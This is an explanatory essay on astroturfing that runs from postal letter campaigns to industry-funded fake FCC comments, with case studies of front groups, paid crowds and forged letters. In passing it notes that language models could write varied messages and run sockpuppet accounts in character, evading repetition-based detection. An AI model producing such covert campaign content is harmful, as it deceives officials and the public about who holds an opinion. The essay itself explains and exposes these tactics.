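# Astroturfing: What Its History Shows About Covert Political Persuasion with AI

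## What astroturfing is and how a campaign is put together

Astroturfing is presenting a sponsored, coordinated campaign as the spontaneous view of independent citizens. The sponsor is whoever pays for or directs the campaign, and can be a company, a party, a government or a pressure group. Officials and the public see only what the campaign shows them, such as letters from constituents, comments under a news story, a residents' association with a website, or a hashtag that seems to be catching on. Sponsors ran these campaigns by post long before social media, and they can now use language models, AI systems that write and interpret text, to write cheaply in many voices.

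The term "astroturfing" is a play on "grass roots". AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome, which installed it in 1966. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reprints an early figurative use from 1972, in which the essayist Sam Smith dismissed that year's populist politicians as salesmen "hawking Astroturf". The best-remembered use came in August 1985 from Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. Congress was considering taxes on employees' fringe benefits and on the growing value of life insurance policies, and the insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail in opposition. Bentsen said that "a fellow from Texas" could tell grass roots from Astroturf, and called the many cards and letters he had received "generated mail".

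*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research literature, says Bentsen's correspondents objected to a tax on alcohol, but the Washington Post report of 7 August 1985, which Word Histories reproduces, gives the subject as insurance. The review rightly asks whether the lobby wrote and posted the letters itself, paid others to do so, or supplied a text that real citizens then signed. The last of these could be ordinary political organising.

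### Where the boundaries run

A company that argues its case under its own name is lobbying, even if the case is one-sided. In *Astroturf*, an economic study of corporate lobbying, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) say a firm astroturfs when it covertly subsidises a like-minded group to lobby when the group would normally have stayed quiet. If the firm openly pays a group to alter its lobbying, they call that a "bear hug". In their analysis, both tactics make lobbying less informative to the official, even though the bear hug is open. Still, an official who knows about a payment can at least allow for it.

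Form letters are harder to classify. A trade union may email its members a draft to send to their representative, who then receives ten thousand identical messages. This is honest organising, because the members exist, they agreed to send the message, and the union is open about its part. It becomes astroturfing if the people whose names appear never agreed, or if the organiser hides its role, even when the signatories are sincere. *Digital astroturfing in politics* (Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues, 2018) counts real sympathisers among the tools of astroturfing, provided that a political actor orchestrated them and the target does not know it.

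Coordination alone does not prove astroturfing, because genuine movements coordinate too. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, describe a spectrum from unrelated users to centrally directed campaigns. Grassroots movements fall in the middle because their members respond to one another rather than to central instructions. Some cases are hard to place on any such spectrum. For example, a movement can begin among citizens and later acquire funders who steer it. It is then useful to ask how much of the activity would have happened without those funders.

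Astroturfing also differs from disinformation, because it misrepresents who is speaking and the message itself may be true. A group that poses as a private individual to post something true is astroturfing, but a politician who publishes a falsehood under their own name is not. Gilewicz and Allard-Huver (2013), in *Digital Parrhesia as a Counterweight to Astroturfing*, explain the difference with three duties that they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault: to speak the truth, to believe it, and to represent oneself honestly while speaking. Astroturfing always breaches the third, whether or not it breaches the others. One of their examples is a French television item from 2010 in which a contented family showed off a new internet box. It caused a scandal when viewers discovered that the "father" was the provider's marketing director and the "mother" its press secretary.

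Fact-checking is therefore a poor defence, because every statement in a campaign can be true. Banning anonymity would also be a flawed solution. As Gilewicz and Allard-Huver point out, individuals may have good reason to conceal their names, such as fear of their neighbours' disapproval or of their government, and organisations exploit the anonymity these people need.

Researchers don't fully agree on where to draw any of these lines. Alloing and colleagues searched the literature from 1986 to mid-2022 and found 2,120 articles that mentioned astroturfing, but only 41 had the term in the title and were devoted to it. They found no stable definition in those 41. Kovic and colleagues, for instance, exclude fake product reviews as merely commercial, which Alloing and colleagues find too narrow. The definitions have in common the intention to make grassroots support look larger than it is.

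### The five parts of a campaign

In a hypothetical case, a city council is considering a 25-cent fee on disposable cups. Brightcup, a cup manufacturer, expects to lose sales and doubts that complaints from a company like itself will sway many people.

Brightcup is the **sponsor**. It supplies the money and sets the goal, which is to have no fee. Kovic and colleagues treat the sponsor's role as the defining one, because the people who type the comments are only carrying out a task. They sort sponsors into governments, parties, interest groups (including companies) and individual politicians. They also distinguish two kinds of target, the public and political actors, and two aims, to affect a policy or someone's standing. Together, these categories give sixteen types of campaign.

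Brightcup hires a public affairs firm, the **intermediary**, which designs the campaign and recruits six temporary workers to run it. This puts some distance between the company and the messages, but it also makes the work harder to supervise. Schoch and colleagues analyse this arrangement as a principal–agent relationship, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it cannot easily observe. The workers do not care about the issue, and Brightcup does not know how little effort they put into each invented resident, so they take short cuts. They paste the same sentence into several accounts, post in bursts, and stop at the end of the working day. Each short cut leaves a coordination trace, a pattern across accounts that independent users would rarely produce.

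The **apparent speakers** are the people or groups who seem to be talking. The firm sets up Keep Coffee Affordable, a front group, which is an organisation that looks independent but takes direction from a hidden sponsor. It persuades a dozen café owners who really do dislike the fee to sign a letter, without telling them who drafted it. It also opens forty sockpuppets, which are online accounts under false identities. Most campaigns don't need invented people. In Hungary's 2022 election, according to Farkas (2026), the influencers who seemed to be grassroots were real people who hid their ties to political actors.

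Messages travel through a **channel**, such as the council's inbox, the letters page of the local paper, or a neighbourhood group on Facebook. The choice affects who can object. Someone posing as a resident in the neighbourhood group may meet a real resident who has never heard of them, whereas other residents don't see an email to a council member. Channels also differ in how much effort they require. Kovic and colleagues distinguish writing something from merely signalling approval, and a worker can add forty likes to a genuine complaint in minutes.

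The **target** is whoever the sponsor wants to influence, here mainly the council members but also the city's residents. The main argument in the firm's letters is that someone who buys a coffee every day would pay about $90 more a year, which is the correct figure.

### Two routes of influence

Brightcup's campaign can work by persuasion. A resident who had not thought about the $90 reads about it and turns against the fee. The disguise helps because a neighbour seems to have nothing to gain, while readers would discount the same arithmetic if it came from the company that sells the cups.

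Astroturfing can also work by changing perceived public opinion, which is what people believe others think. Suppose that another resident still likes the fee after reading forty hostile comments, but concludes that hardly anyone else does. That resident may decide not to speak at the council meeting. Chan (2024), in *Online astroturfing*, argues that astroturfing exploits a general tendency to follow the crowd, so its harm can go well beyond the spread of false information. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, found that only a few astroturfed comments could bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction.

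Officials are vulnerable to this too, because they seldom have a good poll of their own district on the question before them and use letters as a substitute. Writing a letter takes time, so one from an independent citizen is evidence that at least one person cared enough to write. When a sponsor does the work, the number of letters reflects the sponsor's budget rather than how many people cared. An official who suspects this may discount all the letters, including the honest ones. Roughly this happened to the insurers in 1985, when many of the legislators writing the tax bill called their campaign overkill.

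Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional aides and found that they systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. The survey asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 91 offices to estimate support in their districts for five policy proposals, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. Aides who relied more heavily on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. The finding covers interest groups in general, including those that lobby openly, so it shows an opportunity for hidden campaigns but doesn't measure their effect. Incoming mail is also only part of what an office hears, because congressional offices ask stakeholders for their opinions, as Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting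 the Heavenly Chorus*.

### Cost, scale and detectability

Three quantities make it possible to compare a postal campaign of the 1980s with an automated one.

The cost per campaign is everything the sponsor spends, and the cost per message is that total divided by the number of messages. If Brightcup pays $40,000 for planning, the front group and the accounts, and then $5 each for writing 2,000 messages, the campaign costs $50,000, or $25 a message. If the writing became free, the campaign would still cost $40,000. The insurers' figures from 1985 work out to a little over $3 for each piece of mail, assuming that the whole $5 million went toward generating it.

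Scale can mean the number of messages, the number of distinct apparent speakers, or the number of people reached, and a campaign can easily be large by one measure and small by another. For example, forty accounts can post 2,000 comments that nobody reads, and a single letter can reach every member of the council if it runs in the right newspaper.

Detectability is the chance that someone outside the campaign, using the information available to them, recognises it as astroturfing. That chance depends on the observer. A newspaper editor sees one plausible letter, a council clerk sees all of them and may notice a recurring sentence, and a social media company can also see which accounts share an internet address. Recognising that messages are coordinated is easier than proving who paid for them. Any test strict enough to catch most fake citizens will also flag some real ones, so a detection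 rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms.

The three conflict when people do the work. Pasting the same text into many messages saves money and raises volume, but the repetition exposes the campaign. A language model can write each of Brightcup's 2,000 messages afresh, with a voice and local details to suit its supposed author. As an agent, carrying out tasks as well as writing, it can also run the accounts and answer replies in character. Kovic and colleagues observed in 2018 that bots were mostly unable to mimic people persuasively, but language models now can.

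### Why exposed campaigns are a poor sample

When astroturfing succeeds completely, nobody outside the campaign knows it took place. Kovic and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore study only the cases that someone has revealed, and these may differ from the ones that remain hidden.

If investigators exposed 40 of 50 clumsy campaigns and five of 50 careful ones, anyone who studied the 45 known cases would conclude that nearly nine in ten campaigns are clumsy, when the true share is half. They also couldn't work out what share of campaigns is exposed, because they wouldn't know whether the 45 came from a total of 50 or 5,000.

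Estimates of astroturfing's effect have the same problem, and it is not obvious whether they are too high or too low. Kovic and colleagues suspect that crude, automated efforts are both the easiest to detect and the least likely to achieve anything. If so, the known cases understate what astroturfing can do. But journalists and prosecutors have a reason to investigate a campaign that is very large or appears to have swung a decision, which would make the known cases overstate it.

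Even good measurements can be limited to campaigns that have already been caught. Schoch and colleagues searched for accounts that posted or shared identical messages within a minute of each other, and on average this picked out 74% of the accounts in each campaign. But all but one of their 46 campaigns came from Twitter's releases of operations it had already caught, so the 74% is the share of accounts the method finds within known campaigns, not the share of campaigns that are found. The exception is a South Korean operation whose account names came from the laptops of secret service agents, so Twitter could not have selected it with a similar method.

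Kovic and colleagues suggest ways around the bias, such as anonymous interviews with political consultants, and add that a type of campaign that is never found may be very well hidden. It is equally possible that nobody runs such campaigns. Internal papers from a sponsor or its public relations firm are also a selected sample, because they become public only through a court, a leak or an inquiry. But they record what the sponsor planned and paid for, which a count of suspicious messages cannot show.

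## Front groups: what internal documents and inquiries show

A front group gives its sponsor an organisation with members, officers and a phone number that reporters can call. Internal papers and official inquiries describe four such campaigns in unusual detail. The sponsors were an intelligence agency, a foreign government, a cigarette company and an electricity utility, and their spending ranged from about $55,000 to many millions. All four relied on real people, many of whom believed what they were saying.

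### The CIA's private organisations

From about 1950 to 1967 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sponsored ostensibly private American organisations that opposed communism abroad. It created one of them, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, in 1950. At its height the Congress worked in 35 countries and published more than 20 magazines, including the London monthly *Encounter*. The CIA also sponsored the US National Student Association, a confederation of student governments that students had founded in 1947 without the agency's help.

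The CIA paid its front groups through a funding network, without using a public relations firm. Ordinary members did not know where the money came from, but a few people inside each organisation did. *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), an internal CIA history that the agency released in 2025, calls these insiders "brokers". Michael Josselson was the broker at the Congress for Cultural Freedom, and a secret fraternity of officers and alumni did the same job at the National Student Association. The CIA paid most of both organisations' operating budgets, including more than $3 million to the student association over about fifteen years.

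The CIA guided these groups but did not dictate what they said. Members often disagreed with the agency, which saw this as an advantage because open disagreement contrasted well with communist parties that all followed one line. To succeed abroad, the groups also had to look authentic at home, which meant holding real opinions on American controversies. This independence made them hard to manage. The first director of a third group, the American Friends of the Middle East, was so difficult that a more compliant board took over.

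The Congress kept its CIA funding secret for about sixteen years, and the student association did so for about fifteen. The *New York Times* reported the Congress's funding in April 1966, and the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the student association's early in 1967, with help from a former association staff member. The groups shared a funding network, so they were exposed at around the same time. According to Warner, the CIA had understood the risk of exposure from the start but grew complacent, and was already trying to withdraw when *Ramparts* published.

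President Johnson then barred federal agencies from secretly funding American educational and voluntary organisations. The Ford Foundation took over funding the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which lasted under a new name until 1979. In 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, concluded that the secret use of private institutions had blurred the line between public and private action.

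The case that the programme changed the groups it funded is stronger than the case that it changed people's opinions. Allen Dulles, who directed the CIA for most of the 1950s, easily persuaded the Kennedy brothers of the programme's value, but they were already enthusiastic. Stalin's rule and the Korean War also gave students and intellectuals plenty of other reasons to oppose communism, and Warner accepts that they might have moved in the CIA's direction anyway. He argues more convincingly that the money gave the student association an international focus and influence that it might not otherwise have acquired. Warner was a CIA historian who dedicated his book to Josselson's memory, which is a reason to discount his admiration for the brokers somewhat.

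### Citizens for a Free Kuwait

Within weeks of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the exiled Kuwaiti government had set up Citizens for a Free Kuwait to win American support for military action. The government worked through Hill and Knowlton, then one of the world's largest public relations firms. It supplied nearly $12 million, most of which went to the firm, while individual donors gave less than $18,000.

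Hill and Knowlton organised campus events, handed out "Free Kuwait" T-shirts and sent finished video reports to television stations. Its best-known work was a hearing of the Congressional Human Rights Caucus on 10 October 1990. A 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, said she had volunteered at a hospital and seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the floor. The chairmen said they were withholding her full name to protect her family in occupied Kuwait. The caucus was an informal group of members of Congress rather than a committee, and she did not speak under oath, though on television the event looked like any other congressional hearing.

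The firm had registered with the Justice Department as an agent of its Kuwaiti client, as the law required, so anyone who checked could learn of the contract. The public did not learn the witness's identity for about fifteen months. Reporters and human rights investigators who reached Kuwait's hospitals after the war could not confirm her story. In January 1992 John MacArthur, the publisher of *Harper's Magazine*, revealed in the *New York Times* that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. By then the war had been over for almost a year, and nobody faced charges.

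There is no good evidence that the testimony decided the Senate's vote to authorise force, although people often credit it with starting the war. It could have made the difference, because the resolution passed by only 52 votes to 47 and would have failed if three senators had changed sides. President George H. W. Bush repeated the incubator story and senators cited it in debate, but those senators may have been looking for a vivid illustration of a position they already held. The invasion itself was real and undisputed. Bush had sent well over 100,000 troops to the region before Nayirah spoke, and in late November the United Nations Security Council authorised force if Iraq did not withdraw.

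### Philip Morris's smokers and scientists

In 1993 the cigarette maker Philip Morris helped launch two groups, the National Smokers Alliance and The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The US Environmental Protection Agency had just classified second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, which strengthened the case for banning smoking in workplaces and bars. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the Alliance, which presented itself as a voice for smokers. Another firm, APCO, created the Coalition, which presented itself as a voice for scientists. Philip Morris put millions of dollars into the Alliance. The Coalition cost less, at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

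The Alliance sent paid canvassers into bars and bowling alleys to sign up smokers, and it claimed about three million members. Signing up took little effort, so the total is a poor measure of how many people cared, but the recruitment gave the company a list of people to call on. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a guide to the industry's tactics, such groups are useful mainly because they form networks that can mobilise quickly against smoking restrictions.

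The Coalition needed credentials more than a large membership. A former governor of New Mexico chaired it, and it took up scientific disputes well beyond tobacco so that second-hand smoke would look like one of many examples of bad science in government. APCO planned to launch it outside the biggest media markets because it expected harder questions from reporters in those markets. The industry adopted the phrase "junk science" in the same decade. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* traces the phrase's later use by Philip Morris International and by groups that the foundation funded.

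Philip Morris also worked through existing organisations. When Massachusetts proposed to make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients, the company polled the public to learn which other industries would be most useful to recruit as allies. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how trade associations and businesses then gave the impression of broad local opposition.

Reporters identified Philip Morris as a backer of the Alliance fairly early, though the extent of its role took longer to emerge. The Coalition's origins stayed obscure until the late 1990s, when whistleblowers and lawsuits by several states forced the company's files into the open. Both groups faded away around the end of the decade. The release of the files also damaged the company. By 2000, according to *'Public enemy no. 1'*, Philip Morris's own research had found it to be one of the least trusted corporations in the United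 States.

The Alliance lost its most visible campaign, against California's ban on smoking in bars, which took effect in 1998 and survived. The front groups may have delayed restrictions elsewhere, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the industry's open lobbying, lawsuits against regulators and donations to politicians.

### Entergy and the paid audience

The smallest campaign is the best documented. Entergy New Orleans supplies the city's electricity, and the City Council regulates it. In 2016 Entergy applied to build a gas-fired power plant in the east of the city for about $210 million. The city allows the company a return of roughly 11% on such investments, so Entergy stood to make about $23 million. It withdrew the application after demand forecasts fell, then reapplied in July 2017 with a new justification.

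Entergy hired the Hawthorn Group, a public affairs firm in Virginia. Hawthorn then hired Crowds on Demand, a Los Angeles company that supplies people for protests and meetings. Crowds on Demand used two recruiters from out of town. Hawthorn's president told the company to keep the client's name secret.

Hawthorn had first proposed a much bigger campaign, costing up to $663,000, that would recruit 3,000 to 5,000 people to a Facebook group in a single month and assemble a second organisation of prominent New Orleanians. But a public hearing was only weeks away, and Entergy settled for a crowd at the hearing. *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018), a report by the local news site The Lens based on thousands of pages of company records, gives the bills as $32,142 for the hearing in October 2017 and $22,478 for a committee meeting the following February.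 The first bill covered 75 supporters, ten speakers and orange T-shirts. Supporters earned $60 each and speakers $200, so a full turnout would have cost about $6,500, a fifth of the bill. The rest went on organisation, T-shirts and two firms' margins.

The recruiters advertised on Facebook, and word spread among people who worked in the local film industry. Applicants for speaking parts sent in a video of themselves arguing for any position they chose. Those who passed picked from more than 30 talking points and received a finished speech. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and the organisers told them to stay away from reporters and to arrive early enough to fill the room. Entergy's employees and other real supporters wore the same orange shirts as the recruits. Hawthorn's president liked this because it would "lessen the questions about 'who are these people?'" At the October hearing,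 47 speaker cards were in favour of the plant, 32 were against it and 20 were neutral.

Word of the payments began to spread within a week. Danil Faust, a former candidate for the state legislature, had spotted a friend in an orange shirt at the hearing, and the friend had put a finger to his lips. The friend later admitted to Faust that he had been paid, and Faust posted the allegation on Twitter. Entergy's communications manager saw three such allegations over the next few months. According to the records, she never asked Hawthorn whether they were true, though in March she asked for talking points in case they came up. The full story came out in May 2018, after the council had approved the plant, when The Lens published *Actors were paid to support Entergy's power plant*, with accounts and evidence from three participants.

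Entergy's *Report of Investigation* (2018), which followed within days, denied that anyone at the company had known about the payments and blamed Hawthorn for hiring a subcontractor without permission. The council appointed its own investigators, who obtained about 1,200 further documents. According to The Lens' *Entergy investigators*, these included a text message that the chief executive, Charles Rice, sent two weeks before the hearing: "If Hawthorn can get more people I will pay". The investigators concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known". In a later letter to the council, Entergy conceded that it should have known but still denied that it knew. The emails amply support "should have known", but whether Entergy knew is harder to settle, partly because it restricted the investigators' access to text messages.

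In February 2019 the council fined Entergy $5 million, about 90 times what Hawthorn had charged but less than a quarter of the expected profit. In the same vote it dropped its proposals to cancel the plant. The Lens' *Entergy fined $5 million, can move forward with new power plant* (2019) reports that most of the council members had past financial ties to the company through jobs, grants or campaign donations. The council also changed its comment cards to ask speakers whether anyone is paying them, according to its *City Council Revises Public Comment Cards* (2018). A judge voided the plant's approval in June 2019, an appeals court restored it in February 2020, and the plant began operating that May, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Follow the Lawsuit* (2020).

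Susan Guidry, the only council member to vote against the plant, thought the paid crowd had a "phenomenal impact on public opinion". It probably had much less effect on her colleagues. One recruiter had told an actor that the council already supported the plant and that the crowd was there to show that citizens didn't mind. The council's utility advisers recommended building it, and months before the first application they had negotiated a settlement that committed Entergy to "diligent efforts" to develop a new plant in the city. Entergy points to 21 months of proceedings, thousands of pages of expert evidence and a city rule against basing such decisions on public comments. The company had an interest in playing down the crowd's effect, but the final meeting on 8 March 2018 supports its case. Entergy had paid for no supporters that day and opponents dominated the room, yet the council approved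 the plant six to one.

The paid supporters did more certain harm by taking up seats at the February committee meeting, where guards kept out about 50 to 60 members of the public. In *Deep South Center for Environmental Justice* (2020), the Louisiana Fourth Circuit Court of Appeal found that the committee had broken the state's open meetings law. The court left the approval standing because the committee could only make a recommendation and the council had let everyone who waited speak before the final vote.

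### The industry that recruits real supporters

Hiring actors is unusual. Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) is a sociologist's study of American firms that organise public participation for paying clients. It draws on interviews, surveys of the firms and public records. Walker later estimated that there were hundreds of such firms and that about 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared on at least one client list. Much of this work can be done openly, so the estimate does not show how many of those companies astroturf.

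Many of these firms look for people who already have a stake in the issue and make it easier for them to act. Walker opens with the students of for-profit colleges, who in 2010 faced a federal rule that would cut off student aid to courses whose graduates struggled to repay their loans. One of them, Dawn Connor, was training as a veterinary technician at night while working in an animal shelter. She liked her college and was happy to go to Washington to defend it. She became a leading figure in Students for Academic Choice, which collected some 32,000 signatures and co-sponsored a rally with a claimed attendance of more than 2,000 students. The for-profit college industry backed the campaign, but Connor was sincerely worried about losing her funding.

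The government weakened the rule. The final version would have penalised about 5% of for-profit institutions, down from 16% in the draft, with penalties starting three years later than planned. Walker gives groups like the students' some of the credit, but their influence is hard to judge because the colleges had a great deal of money at stake and were fighting the rule themselves.

Walker also finds that unethical astroturfing is often ineffective. He argues that hired campaigns succeed much as citizens' movements do, through resources, allies among policymakers and a well-framed message. A fake crowd provides none of these, only the appearance of support. The finding is plausible, but some of the evidence on what works comes from consultants rating their own campaigns and tactics. Consultants who recruit real supporters have an interest in saying that fakery fails, and the most successful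 fakes may be missing from the evidence.

### What the sponsors could not write for themselves

In 2017, Entergy struggled to recruit enough people. Since 2016, its staff and contractors had been writing speeches for types of speakers such as a resident displaced by Hurricane Katrina or "a single mother of three", in some cases before they had found anyone to deliver them. A public affairs manager told the council's investigators that the company had approached everyone it could, but "most people didn't want to come". A language model would have written the speeches faster, but Entergy would still have been short of people.

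Credentials are also hard to manufacture. The Congress for Cultural Freedom could offer readers well-known writers whose reputations predated the CIA's money, and Nayirah's account carried weight because she seemed to be an eyewitness speaking to members of Congress. Sponsors can sometimes use the credibility of organisations that depend on them. In October 2017 Entergy planned a letter to charities and other bodies it supported, including a community college and the city's council on aging, reminding them of the millions it had donated and asking for their help. Philip Morris, which raised money for AIDS causes, hoped that AIDS organisations would compete with tobacco control groups for state funds and criticise the government's priorities.

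An organisation can also readily explain who its supporters are. Before the first hearing, Hawthorn's president wrote to Entergy that people would want to know why these supporters had turned out and who had brought them, so for any future effort the company should "have an organization behind it". A standing group can provide a spokesman, ask for a meeting and still be there the following month. However, it takes time and money to build, and each person who joins might reveal who is behind it.

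Using a real organisation's name without permission is cheaper. In 2009, a subcontractor on Hawthorn's campaign for the coal industry sent members of Congress fraudulent letters in the names of minority and senior citizens' groups.

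## Forged letters and mass comments sent to officials

That subcontractor was Bonner and Associates, a firm that specialised in generating letters to politicians. In June 2009 the House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, whose funders included Peabody Coal and the Southern Company, had already paid the Hawthorn Group nearly $3 million that year. About two weeks before the vote, Hawthorn gave Bonner a $43,500 contract to collect letters from veterans', minority and senior citizens' organisations in seven congressional districts.

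Bonner's temporary workers telephoned local organisations and sent a letter to any that seemed interested. One worker invented the signatories instead. On his first day, 12 June, he forged five letters from the Charlottesville, Virginia, branch of the NAACP, the country's oldest and largest civil rights organisation, with its seal and the names of officers who did not exist. Over the next few days he forged others from a Hispanic community network, two organisations for older people, an American Legion post and the American Association of University Women. The association no longer had a branch in Charlottesville, and the letter in its name combined one member's home address with the name of another, who had died before the bill came up.

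Bonner discovered the forgeries on 22 or 23 June and fired the worker. Steve Miller, the coal coalition's president, knew by the morning of 25 June, the day before the vote. He sent word through Hawthorn that Bonner must tell the members of Congress immediately, but he did not check that Bonner had done so. He also did not tell his own lobbyists, who were working on Capitol Hill. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. By its own account, Bonner first tried to reach two of the three affected offices on 1 July and got through on 13 July.

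Tom Perriello, the Democrat who represented Charlottesville, said his office first heard about the forgery from the Hispanic network Creciendo Juntos. Bonner had admitted to the network that it had faked a letter in the network's name. Perriello's staff noticed that other letters used similar wording, went back through them and found the five sent in the NAACP's name. The NAACP's Washington office learned of those five from reporters on 31 July. The University Women's headquarters found out from a newspaper article in August.

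The coalition's lawyers examined all 58 letters that Bonner had collected and found 14 to be false or doubtful. *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the record of an October 2009 hearing of the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, contains two explanations. Bonner blamed a rogue employee. Edward Markey, the committee's chairman and a sponsor of the bill, blamed a lack of oversight at every level, and the details support his explanation. Nobody had asked how a new recruit got five letters in a day, and nobody had telephoned the signatories, although Bonner could have done so for all 58 letters in an afternoon. The firm promised to call every signatory in future.

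Markey also argued that the campaign's purpose was to defeat the bill. Miller replied that the coalition only wanted changes, such as a limit on the price of emission permits. An email from Hawthorn weakens that defence. It raised the possibility of dropping one representative from the target list because he would probably vote no anyway.

The other 44 letters came from real organisations that had agreed to send them. But Bonner's talking points for its callers included asking what would happen if a group's electricity bill doubled. Markey said the legislation would cost no more than a postage stamp a day. Bonner could not say whether callers had used the line. If they did, some of the real organisations agreed to send letters on the basis of a false claim.

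Fourteen letters were a tiny share of the mail about the bill. Candice Miller, a Michigan Republican on the committee, said her office alone had received about 10,000 messages. The forger relied on the reputation of organisations that politicians already listened to. That also made the letters risky, because Perriello, who voted for the bill, regularly called these groups for their views and thought it naive to assume he would not eventually speak to them.

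### The net neutrality comments

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and consider them. In spring 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, over five times the previous record.

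Nearly 18 million of the comments sent to the FCC about repealing its net neutrality rules were fake, according to *Fake Comments*, a report that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published in May 2021. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million, all in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that investigators never traced a further 1.6 million comments supporting the rules, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. Some accounts, including Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*, attribute all 9.3 million fake comments on that side to the student, but the investigators treated the untraced comments as a separate group.

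Fake comments supporting net neutrality therefore slightly outnumbered fake comments opposing it, but only the industry's campaign had a known sponsor. The student made up identities, while the industry's contractors attributed comments to real people who had not written them, some of them dead.

That sponsor was Broadband for America, a non-profit organisation whose members included AT&T, Comcast and Charter. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured the repeal, and the group's planners thought that a show of public support, along with press work and filings by economists, would give him "volume and intellectual cover". Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes an email from an industry executive and former FCC chairman who wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

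Press accounts differ on what the campaign cost. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on generating comments, or about 50 cents for each fake one. Gizmodo reports that this money went to three firms, but it also says nine firms took part, and the three it names account for only about 5.4 million of the comments. Those three firms later agreed to pay New York a similar amount, $4.4 million. Neither figure covers the rest of the industry's effort to repeal the rules, which included press outreach, social media and its own filings.

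### How lead generators made up consent

The industry did not plan to invent supporters. It paid for lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details and their agreement to an offer or message. For nearly 80% of the comments, the plan was to use a technique called co-registration:

1. A person visits a website that offers a reward, such as a gift card, a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product, and enters a name and contact details to claim it.
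2. Beside the offer, the site shows an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality.
3. If the person accepts, the lead generator records the answer and passes the details to its client.
4. An intermediary attaches a comment to each name and uploads the comments to the FCC in bulk.

The remaining 20% or so were to come from advertisements on other websites. One firm supplied mock-ups of a banner that could collect people's details inside the advertisement. Wireless Estimator's *NY AG fines three companies $615K for faked net neutrality comments* reproduces them.

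If the plan had worked, the signatories would have been real, though not necessarily committed. But nearly every lead generator skipped the third step and instead took names and addresses it already held, then told its clients that these people had agreed. Fluent, the largest of these firms, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments and never asked anyone for consent.

LCX, a small advertising firm in California, claimed its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of their names from records that a hacker had stolen and posted online in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Most of the rest came from a list LCX had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

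Lead generators sell names, so they earn more by delivering more of them. Suppose a client pays 30 cents a name and one visitor in 50 accepts the invitation. To earn $30,000 honestly, a firm has to show the invitation to five million people. It can earn the same amount almost at once by copying 100,000 rows from an old database. The client receives a similar spreadsheet either way, and can tell the difference only by contacting some of the people on it.

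The clients had little incentive to do that, because they were buying volume too. Media Bridge, the political consultancy that hired LCX, advertised that a client who spent a million dollars would most likely get more than a million people advocating its position. Several firms also stood between the sponsor and the names. Broadband for America hired the strategist Ralph Reed, who hired Media Bridge, which hired LCX. Reed's lawyer said vendors had assured his company that they were validating the data. Media Bridge denied any fraud and pointed out that it had submitted the comments under its own name.

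Fluent and the two firms that settled alongside it had worked on more than 100 advocacy campaigns besides the one on net neutrality. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that LCX fabricated consent for some 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. Across these campaigns, investigators counted more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

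### How the fraud came to light

People noticed the fake comments within weeks. In May 2017 reporters contacted some of the people whose names were on identical comments against the rules, and several denied writing them. "I have no idea where that came from," one told a news site, according to Fortune (2017). Others found comments in the names of relatives who had died. Sarah Reeves of Oregon found one in the name of her mother, Annie, who had died more than a year earlier, and another in her own name that took the opposite side to hers.

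Repeated text was another sign of fake comments. The data scientist Jeffrey Fossett found one comment repeated 440,000 times, almost 40% of all the comments the FCC had received by mid-May. Pressman (2017), in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*, reported Fossett's estimate that 97% of the remaining comments favoured keeping the rules. Some of the later fakes were harder to spot because a computer had reworded them. In November Jeff Kao, another data scientist, grouped comments by similarity instead of searching for exact matches, and found 1.3 million variations on one template. The program had swapped phrases but left the same bad grammar in many, such as "a exploitation of the open Internet".

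Neither analysis could establish fraud alone, because honest campaigns use form letters too.

The FCC expected a flood of comments and let organisations upload them in bulk, which happened to leave a record of who had sent each file. A freelance journalist, Jason Prechtel, obtained details of these uploads under freedom of information law. In 2019 BuzzFeed News' investigation *The New Way To Hack Democracy* compared the email addresses in the uploads with lists from known data breaches. Of 1.9 million comments that Media Bridge had uploaded, 94% used an address from one breach, at a company called Modern Business Solutions.

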